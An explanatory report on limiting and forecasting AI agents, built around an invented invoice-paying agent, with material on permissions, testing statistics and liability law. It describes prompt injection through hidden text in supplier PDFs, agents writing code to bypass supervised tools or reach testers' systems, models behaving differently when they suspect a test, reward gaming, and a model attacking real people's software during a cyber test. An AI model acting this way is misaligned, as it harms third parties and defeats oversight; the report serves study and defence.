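# Governing AI systems whose behaviour cannot be predicted: limits on capabilities and permissions

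## What an agent is, and what can be limited

An AI agent is a software system that receives a goal, chooses its own steps and acts through tools such as email, databases or payments. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and process invoices. Most rules for software assume that someone can say in advance what a program will do, test that it does so, and take responsibility if it does something else. That assumption often fails for agents because they choose many of their steps while they run. People who govern agents can try to forecast their behaviour better. They can also limit what an agent can do, what it may access and which sequences of actions it may complete, and make sure that someone can stop it and undo its work.

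The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), notes that there is no consensus on the definition of "agent". It names some common features: agents plan, decide and act with a degree of independence, over several steps, towards a user's goal. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent works "with little to no human oversight". This addition is awkward for governance because the amount of oversight is one of the things an organisation can set.

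### An agent that pays invoices

For example, a manufacturer's accounts department might run an accounts-payable agent. Suppliers email invoices to a shared mailbox. The agent reads the mail, compares each invoice with the purchase order (what the company ordered) and the goods receipt (what the warehouse recorded on delivery), and pays what is due. Accountants call this comparison three-way matching.

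Similar products exist. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* describes an agent that watches a mailbox, extracts the data from each invoice, identifies the supplier and prepares a purchase invoice in Business Central, Microsoft's accounting software. Business Central added three-way matching in version 27.3, according to Dynamics Communities' *Purchase Order Matching with the Business Central Payables Agent*. Microsoft's agent only drafts the invoice, whereas the agent in the example also sends the money. A person must approve the draft before anything enters the books, according to Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*.

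Suppose a supplier bills for 40 pumps at $600 each, $24,000 in all, but the warehouse received only 38. Two runs of the agent on this invoice might go as follows.

| Step | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the email and the invoice | Reads the email and the invoice |
| 2 | Looks up the order: 40 pumps | Searches older mail and finds the supplier's promise to credit two missing pumps |
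| 3 | Looks up the goods receipt: 38 pumps | Looks up the goods receipt: 38 pumps |
| 4 | Emails the supplier to ask for a corrected invoice | Looks up the order: 40 pumps at $600 |
| 5 | Leaves the invoice unpaid | Pays $22,800 |
| 6 | | Emails the supplier to explain the deduction |

A careful clerk might do either, but only one results in $22,800 leaving the company by evening. An agent's execution path is the sequence of steps it has taken on a task so far, and these two paths diverge at the second step.

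A fixed payment script has no such freedom. For every invoice, it looks up the order and the receipt. If the supplier, quantity and price agree, it schedules the payment. Otherwise, it puts the invoice in a queue for a clerk. Anyone who can read the code can tell that the bill for 40 pumps will always go in the queue. By contrast, the steps of Microsoft's agent "aren't hardcoded", and the AI picks each one based on the context.

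The pump invoice is invented, but researchers have measured this kind of variation. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times each on 19 office tasks, or 1,140 runs. The simulated tools always gave the same answer to the same request, so any difference between runs came from the model. On a consistency scale where 1 means identical, the order of tools averaged 0.87 and the details passed to them averaged 0.69. The models are older than today's, and most of the differences in detail were harmless, such as searching for "alice" instead of "Alice". Differences could do harm in a payment, where the details are an amount and an account number. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, found between 2.3 and 4.2 distinct action sequences per ten runs of the same question.

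An agent's freedom to choose is also the reason to use one. One task in *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a test suite for agents, asks the agent to match six invoices against their purchase orders and goods receipts. In one variant, the test software corrects a goods receipt when the agent first reads it, and a good agent notices that an invoice that used to match no longer does. *TRACE* (2026) gives a worked example in which an agent checking a $45,000 invoice missed a flag in the supplier's record that required a review by the procurement department. The written procedure never mentioned that field, and the agent moved on. Nobody can tell from the procedure alone whether an agent will catch such a flag on a given day.

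### From text to action

An agent is built around a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that produces text in response to what it receives. IMDA lists seven other components, including planning, controls and logging, but instructions, memory and tools are enough to follow the example. Instructions set out the model's role and limits, for example "pay only invoices that match an order". Memory holds information from earlier steps or tasks, such as the supplier's promise of a credit. Tools connect the model to other systems, here the mailbox, the order database and the bank. Ordinary software, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the harness, connects these parts and keeps the model running from one step to the next.

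The model itself pays nobody. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the developer's documentation for its Claude models, sets out the sequence:

1. The company's software sends the model the task and a list of tools, with the form that each request must take.
2. The model returns a structured request, for instance the name of the payment tool with a supplier number and the amount 22,800.
3. The software reads the request and carries out the operation.
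4. The software sends the result back to the model, which either makes another request or finishes.

Until the third step, the payment is only text. A company can therefore put a gate between the second and third steps. The gate is a component outside the agent that checks each proposed action and allows or refuses it. Many systems have no such gate. *AGENTCAP* (2026) observes that agents with tools remove an old distinction in computer security between proposing an action and authorising it, because the software does whatever the model requests. Where a gate can go also depends on who runs the tool. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and the operation has usually finished before the customer's software sees the request.

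What an agent can do depends heavily on its tools. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) sorts 177,436 publicly available tools into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which change something outside the agent. Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of total use, estimated from downloads, between November 2024 and February 2026. The paper also separates narrow tools from general ones. A tool that can only pay registered suppliers is narrow, while one that controls a mouse and a web browser is general. With the right passwords, an agent can use that general tool to do nearly anything a clerk can do at a desk.

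### Permission, authority and least privilege

A permission is a right granted to an agent to perform a given operation on a given thing. The accounts-payable agent has permission to read the mailbox, orders, receipts and the supplier register, to send email, and to order payments from the company's bank account. It does not have permission to edit the register, which holds the suppliers' bank details.

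Now suppose that an older program in the same company reads messages at an internal address and updates the register whenever one arrives in the right format. The agent can write to that address, so it can change where a supplier's money goes, although no list of its permissions shows this. An agent's authority is everything it can bring about with its permissions, including through other programs and agents. The distinction between permissions and authority comes from computer security, where Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* (2003) made it central. In the mailing-list discussion that Nicol (2026) opened in *Permity*, Alan Karp pointed out that if a service changes its behaviour, the authority of everyone who may call it changes too, while their permissions stay the same. An upgrade to the register program could therefore increase the agent's authority.

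Least privilege is the principle that a program should hold only the permissions its task needs. Miller and Shapiro remark that the classic formulation leaves open whether to minimise permissions or authority, and that the difference is enormous. Even if the accounts-payable agent's permissions were cut to a short list, it could still act through the register program. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes a second difficulty with agents. The authority a task needs can change as the work uncovers new subgoals, so a fixed set of permissions wide enough for every task will be too wide for most of them. The accounts-payable agent needs only read access to check the pump invoice. It needs permission to make payments at only one step, and on the first run it did not need that permission at all.

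Excess permissions matter more when outsiders can influence the agent, as they can when it reads supplier emails. Prompt injection is text planted in material an agent reads that steers it away from its user's wishes. A fraudster might add white text on a white background to a PDF invoice, stating that the supplier has changed banks and that the agent should pay a new account. David C's 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, explains that this works because a language model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data, only a stream of text to continue. He doubts that anyone will ever fully fix the problem and advises designers to plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

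The company could instruct the agent never to trust new bank details in an invoice. Instructions and training are behavioural controls, which make unwanted actions less likely but not impossible. IMDA warns that an agent may bypass or "forget" limits that exist only in its instructions.

AI researchers and security engineers use the word "capability" for different things. In AI, a capability is something a model is able to do, whether or not anyone allows it. A model that can write a convincing letter in a supplier's style has that capability even if it has no way to send mail. In computer security, Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* defined a capability as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder may use the object it names. This report calls such a ticket a capability token.

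Miller and Shapiro illustrate the effect of such a token by comparing two ways of copying a file on a Unix computer. One command receives the names of two files as text, and must run with all of the user's rights to the file system to open them. The other receives the two files already open, so it needs no other access to the file system. Similarly, the accounts department could give its agent a token for one payment of up to $22,800 to one supplier, instead of standing access to the bank account. Removing a capability requires changing the model, while removing a capability token only reduces what the model can access.

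### Predicting and bounding

Predicting an agent means saying which action it will take, and bounding it means saying which actions it cannot take. "The agent will pay $22,800 on Thursday" is a prediction, which would be true in the second run but not in the first. "The agent will not pay any account outside the supplier register" is a bound. If the bank refuses payments to all other accounts, the bound holds in both runs and in any run the company has not thought of.

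Miller and Shapiro argue that nobody can predict in general whether a program will come to have a certain permission, but a cautious analysis can return a reliable "no" or a "maybe". An analyst seldom knows exactly the set of things an agent can bring about, *R*, but can work out a larger set, *B*, that is certain to contain it. Nothing outside *B* will happen, but the analysis does not show whether, or how often, anything inside it will. An analyst who knows only how the permissions are arranged has to assume that every program in the chain might do anything it is permitted to do, while one who also knows that the register program ignores any change a clerk has not signed can work out a smaller *B*.

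A limit on an agent is only as reliable as the search for other ways to reach the blocked outcome. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) compared coding agents by checking which of 599 sensitive outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project or reading stored passwords, each could bring about in different modes. One of these agents, OpenCode, has a planning mode that blocks its ordinary file editor but still allows typed system commands, which can also edit files. As a result, OpenCode could bring about the same 537 outcomes in planning mode as in normal mode.

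A system's predictability does not determine whether it is dangerous. If the accounts-payable agent can only read the orders and write its own notes, it may go through the records differently every time, but it cannot move the company's money. Similarly, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that an agent without the means to send email "cannot be hijacked into sending email". A script that pays every invoice under $500 without checking for an order is predictable, but a fraudster who learns of it can send bills for $499 until the account is empty.

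Limits also have a weakness, because an agent can stay within them and still be wrong. For example, paying the full $24,000 for 38 pumps breaks no rule about registered accounts. A company that wants to know how often its agent will make such mistakes still needs some kind of forecast.

### Range of action and autonomy

Two scales describe how much an organisation has handed over to an agent. One is the range of actions open to the agent, which IMDA calls its action-space and says depends on its tools and the permissions on them. (IMDA also calls this "authority" or "capabilities", which adds a third meaning of "capabilities".) The other is autonomy, how far the agent decides its own steps without a person's involvement. IMDA uses a software engineering agent to illustrate the corners of the chart these two scales form. For an accounts payable agent, the corners might look like this:

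| | Less autonomy | More autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower range | Reads one invoice and its order and drafts a booking; a clerk confirms each step | Searches mail, orders and receipts in any order it chooses and lists discrepancies; it cannot send or pay |
| Wider range | Can pay, write to anyone and edit the supplier register; a clerk confirms each action | Pays, writes to suppliers and edits the register on its own judgement |

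IMDA's risk factors link the scope of an agent's actions to how severe a failure would be, and its autonomy to how likely a failure is. Both are design choices. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) argues that developers can vary autonomy without changing the model. The World Economic Forum (2025) distinguishes autonomy from authority, and describes a robot vacuum cleaner as having medium autonomy and low authority. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines autonomy separately from permission, in five levels that run from only observing, through acting after approval, to acting alone and delegating to other agents. The separation is not complete, because the lowest levels also rule out any consequential effect and so limit which actions the agent can take.

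Chen and colleagues found that the scales move independently. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, could reach 597 of the 599 outcomes when it had to ask its user for approval and all 599 in its "Full Access" mode, but the share of reachable outcomes it could bring about alone rose from 53% to 100%. In Google's Gemini CLI, the planning mode removed system commands altogether, and the range of reachable outcomes fell from 552 to 76.

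Codex also has a mode in which a second language model gives the approvals. Chen and colleagues give it the same score as the mode with a human approver, because two participants must still agree on the same 279 outcomes. This mode belongs with Full Access under the definition of autonomy used here, because no person takes part.

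## How far testing can forecast what an agent will do

Before the manufacturer lets its accounts-payable agent send money, it will probably test the agent on old invoices and count the mistakes. That count can be a good forecast of common mistakes on familiar invoices, but it does not reliably predict rare mistakes or how the agent will handle invoices unlike the old ones. Some agents also act differently when they are being tested.

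### Where the variation comes from

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each point it gives every possible next token a probability, and software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose that after reading the pump invoice, the model gives a 60% chance to text that looks up the order and 40% to text that searches older mail. The company will then see both paths within a few runs. Developers can make the agent more repeatable on an invoice it has already processed by having the software always take the most likely token, although small rounding differences between servers may still change the result. This doesn't show what the agent will do with a new invoice.

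New inputs are a problem for all software, but testers can read an ordinary program's code to see which differences between inputs matter. The fixed payment script uses only the supplier, quantity and price, so a tester can try one invoice of each kind. Any word on an invoice could change what a language model does, including a polite note about late delivery or a line of hidden text from a fraudster.

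The model also chooses each tool based on what earlier steps returned. With five tools and ten steps, there are 5^10, or nearly ten million, possible sequences, before counting the details the agent passes to each tool. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) reports execution paths ranging from a handful of steps to thousands. Longer paths leave more room for error. If each step is right 99% of the time and nothing corrects a mistake, all the steps in a ten-step path will be right about 90% of the time, compared with about 37% for a hundred-step path. Real agents often correct their own mistakes, so these figures are only a rough guide.

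An agent that can write and run code can also make tools that its developers never listed. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a small function to send email directly, bypassing the email tool the company supervises. They add that, as of March 2026, most company agents did not have unrestricted use of code. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, saw something similar in a cybersecurity test that a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve. The agent wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage.

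Interacting with other agents makes an agent's behaviour more variable. If the pump supplier uses an agent to handle billing, the messages that the manufacturer's agent receives will depend on what it sent earlier, and a test with a fixed set of supplier emails would not reproduce this. Kaptein and colleagues describe a bank where one agent advises clients and another trades. The adviser reads confidential information about a deal and then asks the trading agent for help. Together they breach the barrier that the bank must keep between the two departments, but testing either agent alone would not reveal the breach because each keeps to its own rules.

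Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Clawed and Dangerous* that no limited set of tests can rule out unsafe behaviour when an agent meets new inputs and new combinations of tools. Analysing the agent's software instead of running it may not rule it out either, because there is a proof that no such analysis works for every program.

### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, applies to any behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as paying an unregistered account at some point. It states that no checking program can read every possible program and always answer correctly whether it has that behaviour.

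The proof shows that such a checker could do something known to be impossible. Suppose the checker for payments exists. For any program P, a programmer could switch off P's payments and write a new program that runs P to the end and then pays $1 to an unregistered account. The new program makes that payment only if P finishes, so the checker would reveal whether P finishes or runs for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every P. If one could, a programmer could use it to write a program that checks whether it will itself finish and then does the opposite, which is a contradiction. So the checker for payments cannot exist, and the same construction works for other behaviours.

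The theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but it still allows proofs about particular ones. Anyone can verify the fixed payment script by reading it. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a proof that seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code, matches its specification. A checker that sometimes answers "maybe", as in Miller and Shapiro's cautious analysis of permissions, can still be right whenever it answers "no".

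Rice's theorem also assumes unlimited time and memory. A language model does a fixed amount of arithmetic to produce each token, so the theorem does not rule out analysing that step. The analysis is hard because large models contain billions of numbers and the possible inputs are practically endless. The theorem is more directly relevant to an agent that can write and run any program.

An outside limit on an agent can hold even when no one can forecast what the agent will do. For example, a bank can pay only accounts on the supplier register by checking each account number against a list, which takes a program small enough for people to verify.

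### What a clean test record proves

Without a proof, the company has only test results. If the agent processes *n* test invoices without a serious mistake, its true failure rate could be zero or a small number that the test was too short to reveal.

If *p* is the chance of failure on each run, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

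After 10,000 clean runs, the bound is 3 failures in 10,000. A manufacturer with 200 invoices a day could still expect a failure about every 17 working days. A payments company that runs the same agent a million times a day could have 300 failures a day. It would need three million clean runs to lower its bound to one failure a day.

The rule assumes that the tester notices every failure. If the checks catch only half of them, the bound doubles, and the payments company could have 600 failures a day. UK AISI treats its counts of cheating by models as lower bounds because the software that looks for cheating may miss some.

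The rule also assumes that the test runs are independent and that each has the same chance of failure as a run in real use. Suppose the 10,000 runs consist of 100 invoices processed 100 times each. If success depends mainly on the invoice, the repeats add almost nothing, and the bound for a new invoice is closer to 3/100, or 3%. In real use, failures also tend to share a cause. When a large supplier changes the layout of its invoices, the agent may misread all of them at once. A fraudster is looking for failures and will resend any PDF that fools the agent, so the failure rate among his invoices may be close to 100% whatever the test showed. More test runs on the old invoices would not account for new layouts or fraud.

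Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how failures can cluster. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which its Claude models might have had internet access, and found three cases where a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. That is an average of one in 47,000. If failures occurred independently at that rate, a test of 10,000 runs would find none about four times in five. But all three happened in tests built by the same partner, which had mistakenly connected the models to the internet while telling them that they were in a simulation. The average is therefore too low for those tests and probably too high for others. The first search also overlooked a group of transcripts that contained a fourth case. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, but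 most of these cannot be used to estimate the failure rate, because a model without internet access could not have failed in this way.

### Consistency on easy questions

A model's usual test score is the share of questions it answers correctly on one try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much that score leaves out about a model's reliability. It used 136 groups of four closely related questions, 544 in all, on tasks such as counting mugs in a picture or putting a list in order. People working alone on one question from each group got 91% right, typically in about a minute. The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times, then calculated the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, giving 16 correct answers in a row.

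| Model | Correct on one try | All 16 correct | All 16 correct if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

The last column is the first score multiplied by itself 16 times. The models did better than that because their errors were concentrated on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra got most questions either right every time or wrong every time. Across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right, and half from questions that it got right only some of the time. A tester can find the first kind with a single attempt at the right question, but needs repeated attempts to find the second.

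Finding the right question is difficult, however. Among the twelve best models, in most groups with any failure, the model went wrong on only one question and answered the other three correctly on all six tries. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, although the researchers had checked that it followed the same logic as the others. For the accounts department, success on three similar invoices is therefore limited evidence about a fourth.

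About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, and more time to reason did little to fix these errors. With more time, Gemini 4 Carbon went from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones. Scanned invoices and handwritten delivery notes belong to the weaker, visual category.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had failed, and they tested single answers without tools, so these percentages are not failure rates for everyday work. An agent with tools can check its work, but it also has more steps to get wrong. The paper cites Rabanser and colleagues (2026), who found that agents' consistency from run to run has improved more slowly than their average accuracy.

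### Behaviour under test

A forecast from testing also depends on the agent behaving in the test as it would in real use. Models now commonly recognise that they may be in a test, which researchers call "evaluation awareness". UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in pre-release tests, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

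Other measurements give lower figures because they count different things. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, counted how often a model said it suspected a test. The news site Forkast reported a rate of 16% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, so the rate does not rise with every new model. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity, and counted only cases where awareness of a test appeared to influence a choice. This happened in 43% of the transcripts in its automated audit of Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic published little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Forecasters need that information to correct for the effect.

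The experiments that do measure the effect have produced conflicting results about its direction. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported that models did more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of being tested, which would make test results too optimistic. A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) suggests the same. It used a task that deliberately offered an easy way to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but cut the older Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

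Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite gap at OpenAI. They studied six models on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do, and all six did worse in the tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's actual purpose raised its score substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose lowered the score. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the purpose. On this evidence, tests can underestimate as well as overestimate how well an agent will behave, and a company cannot apply one standard correction to all its results.

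Bad behaviour also matters when the model took the situation for a test. In July 2026, during a UK AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into software belonging to real people outside the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in a simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise testers to count such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

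### What forecasts get right

Some features of AI systems have long been predictable. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli et al., 2022) describes how a model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, falls along a smooth curve as developers use more data and computing power. Developers can plot this curve in advance. But particular abilities seemed to arrive suddenly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion parameters was right 8% of the time, and the version with 175 billion was right 80% of the time.

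Later work made many of these jumps look less mysterious. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that they often came from all-or-nothing scoring. If a model's accuracy on each step of a ten-step problem rises steadily from 70% to 95%, its chance of solving the whole problem rises from 3% to 60%. With partial credit, the improvement looks gradual. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto showed in *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024) that results from smaller models could predict several supposedly sudden abilities of larger ones. Such predictions help developers decide when to test for dangerous capabilities, but they are less useful to an accounts department, where one wrong digit in an account number still sends a payment to the wrong place.

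Forecasts of behaviour in use have improved as well. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new OpenAI model write the next reply. They counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies and later compared the counts with misbehaviour after release. Across the GPT-5 series, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When the rate of a type of forbidden content changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's older tests, which were built from prompts that had caused trouble before. The replayed conversations also prompted far less evaluation awareness than ordinary tests, because nearly everything in them was real.

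A forecast of this quality is useful. If the manufacturer expects 20 wrong payments in 100,000 and knows that the true figure is probably between 4 and 100, it can set money aside and decide how many payments a clerk should check. But some forecasts are much further off. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues expected 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies of "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward, but the real rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. Most of that error appears to come from differences between the simulation and the conditions in which the released model ran. Overall, the method did no better for that model than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It did better mainly where rates had changed a lot.

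These forecasts covered single replies in ChatGPT and excluded conversations with file attachments, a setting quite different from that of an agent that reads PDF invoices and moves money. In a separate experiment, the researchers simulated agents that make heavy use of tools. Tools whose responses depend on the state of an outside system were difficult to simulate, though the simulated tools showed promise. The manufacturer could try something similar by replaying last year's mail to a new version of its agent, using a simulated bank connection. The simulation would have to respond as the bank does, and suppliers would not be there to answer the agent's emails.

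Testing is also good at finding fairly common faults, even when it cannot measure rare ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs out of 43 in which Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the July test and affected real people or organisations. At that rate, a single run would have had about a four in five chance of showing nothing wrong, and ten runs about a one in ten chance. The model could reach real people and organisations because the testers had deliberately left internet access on, which UK AISI no longer does as standard.

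## Where law and risk management assume predictable software

Regulators and courts usually expect a company that uses an agent to work out beforehand what could go wrong, take precautions, and explain any failure afterwards. The fixed payment script fits those expectations much better than the accounts-payable agent. Some legal duties apply even to failures that nobody could have foreseen, but those duties leave other problems unsolved.

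### The four-stage risk cycle

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) examines four areas of regulation: EU and UK rules for online platforms, data protection law, UK financial regulation and the EU AI Act. All four rely heavily on companies' internal risk management, which is meant to follow the same four-stage cycle. The company identifies risks, installs safeguards, monitors for failures, and then corrects the system and improves the safeguards.

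The cycle suits the payment script. Someone reading the code might notice that the script would pay an invoice twice if a supplier sent it twice. A programmer then adds a check for invoice numbers already paid. If a duplicate still gets through, perhaps because the supplier typed an extra space in the number, the script will make the same mistake every time. The programmer can reproduce the failure, fix it, and run the invoice again to check the fix.

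For the agent, each stage calls for knowledge that the company has only in part:

| Stage | What the company needs to know | What it knows about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identify risks | Which harmful actions the agent might take | The common mistakes on familiar invoices, but few of the rare ones |
| Install safeguards | What leads to those actions and what would block them | How to block payments to unregistered accounts, but perhaps not that another program can edit the register |
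| Monitor | What a failure looks like | Every payment the agent made, though a wrong one can look like a right one |
| Correct | Why the agent failed and whether a change has worked | What the agent did, but often not why |

Suppose the agent pays the full $24,000 for the 38 pumps. The money goes to a registered supplier and the amount matches the invoice, so the error shows up only when someone compares the payment log with the goods receipt. If a manager asks the agent why it paid, it will give a plausible explanation, but Reed and colleagues warn that the explanation may be unrelated to the real cause. The manager adds an instruction to check every goods receipt, then runs the invoice ten more times without a mistake. By the calculation behind the rule of three, the failure rate on that invoice could still be as high as 26%.

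Reed and colleagues also argue that a single breach by an agent is little help in predicting whether it will happen again. This is too pessimistic for failures that recur every time, which were common in Kelly and colleagues' tests. A company that finds such a failure can reproduce it and check whether a change fixes it, much as the programmer did with the script.

### Knowledge and control in different hands

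All four areas of regulation assume that the people responsible for an activity understand its risks and can control them. Fraser and Suzor argued in *Locating fault for AI harms* (2025) that accountability makes sense only if the responsible party has both the knowledge and the control. With an agent, one party can have the knowledge and another the control. An accounts manager who has read the developer's safety report may know that the model sometimes obeys text hidden in documents, but she can't retrain it. The developer can retrain the model but doesn't know about the old program that updates the manufacturer's supplier register.

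According to Reed and colleagues, this causes different problems in each area:

| Area | What the rules require | Where an agent causes difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Online platforms | Assess and reduce the risks of illegal or harmful content | The rules mostly assume that a user supplied the content |
| Data protection | Achieve set outcomes, such as fair and lawful use of personal data, and be able to prove it | The organisation may be unable to explain why the agent used someone's data |
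| UK financial services | Achieve set outcomes for customers, with senior managers personally responsible | A manager may answer for an action that nobody at the firm could foresee |
| EU AI Act | Follow set processes for testing, documentation and monitoring | The processes may not fit risks that lawmakers did not anticipate |

With platform rules, the difficulty is sometimes whom the law covers. The UK's Online Safety Act applies to content that users generate, upload or share on a service. Reed and colleagues ask how it would apply to an AI public relations agent whose only instruction is to promote a company's business, and which decides for itself what to create and post. A similar gap appeared when Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, investigated illegal AI-generated images on the social network X. Ofcom could examine how X handled the risk of users seeing the images, but had no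 power to investigate how the separate Grok service created them.

Reed and colleagues base their diagnosis on legal texts and cases, so they don't measure how much worse companies manage risk once they use agents. Many companies manage risk poorly even without agents. Ofcom's review of the first year of risk assessments under the Online Safety Act found that many platforms left out important information about governance and did not clearly identify who was responsible for the assessment. Microsoft funded Reed and colleagues' research, although their main proposals include bringing suppliers such as Microsoft within the regulation of their customers.

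At least one other firm usually turns the developer's model into a payables product before it reaches the manufacturer. According to Reed and colleagues, the company at the end of this chain may not learn of a risk because a firm earlier in the chain keeps it confidential, because that firm doesn't know it created the risk, or because the risk exists only in combination. For example, the developer may know how often its model follows planted text, the software firm may know that its product can email any address inside the company, and the manufacturer's IT staff may know about the register program. Only someone who knew all three facts would see that text hidden in a supplier's PDF could redirect the company's payments.

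The manufacturer could ask for such information in its contract with the software firm, but it would have to know what to ask for, and suppliers are likely to resist making promises about behaviour they cannot predict. Contracts can also make matters worse. Tschider, a law professor at Loyola University Chicago, argues that contractual limits on liability distance the makers of AI products from the harm those products cause.

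### The incentive to monitor less

Monitoring an AI agent can expose a company to liability because it creates a record of when the company learned of a problem. A company that barely monitors its agent can plausibly say that it didn't know. A single finding can also matter under several laws. Reed and colleagues give the example of a bank whose monitoring for the UK financial regulator reveals bias in an AI system, which could point to breaches of financial rules, data protection law and the AI Act. They conclude that companies will prefer not to know about a problem when the knowledge would come too late to prevent harm but early enough to establish responsibility.

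Rane (2026) similarly argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that the people best able to foresee harmful behaviour have the least incentive to do so. A developer could run a thousand more tests on scanned invoices, but each failure it found would make it harder to claim later that nobody could have foreseen the problem.

The incentive is weaker for some harms than for others. The manufacturer loses its own money when the agent overpays, so it has a good reason to check the payments even if the law doesn't require it. It has less reason to look for harm to other people, such as self-employed suppliers whom the agent always pays last. Ignorance is also an uncertain defence, since courts can ask what a careful company should have known. Regulators can also reward openness. Under the enforcement policy of the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which Reed and colleagues cite, companies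 can expect credit for reporting their own failures. Nobody has measured which of these incentives is stronger for companies that run agents.

### Foreseeability in negligence

Negligence law compensates people harmed by someone else's carelessness. According to Lawfare, a claim in the United States usually requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, a causal link and an injury. Foreseeability limits liability. A driver who runs a red light is liable to the pedestrian he hits, but probably not to a shopkeeper across town who loses a sale because the pedestrian never arrived.

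*Negligence and AI's Human Users* (Selbst, 2020) is the standard account of how AI strains the legal idea of foreseeability. Selbst considers AI tools that advise a person, such as software that recommends a treatment to a doctor, and asks what would be unforeseeable about their errors. Depending on the element of the claim, courts ask whether a defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm, the particular risk or the person harmed. Selbst concludes that with advisory tools, all of these are usually foreseeable. A wrong diagnosis from software injures a patient in the same way as any other wrong diagnosis, and a doctor should notice an absurd recommendation. The law does not require anyone to foresee exactly how the harm comes about.

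He illustrates the difference with AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. One of its moves was so strange that an expert took it for a mistake, but it was still a move in a game of Go. Phoning in a bomb threat to avoid losing would have been unpredictable in a completely different sense.

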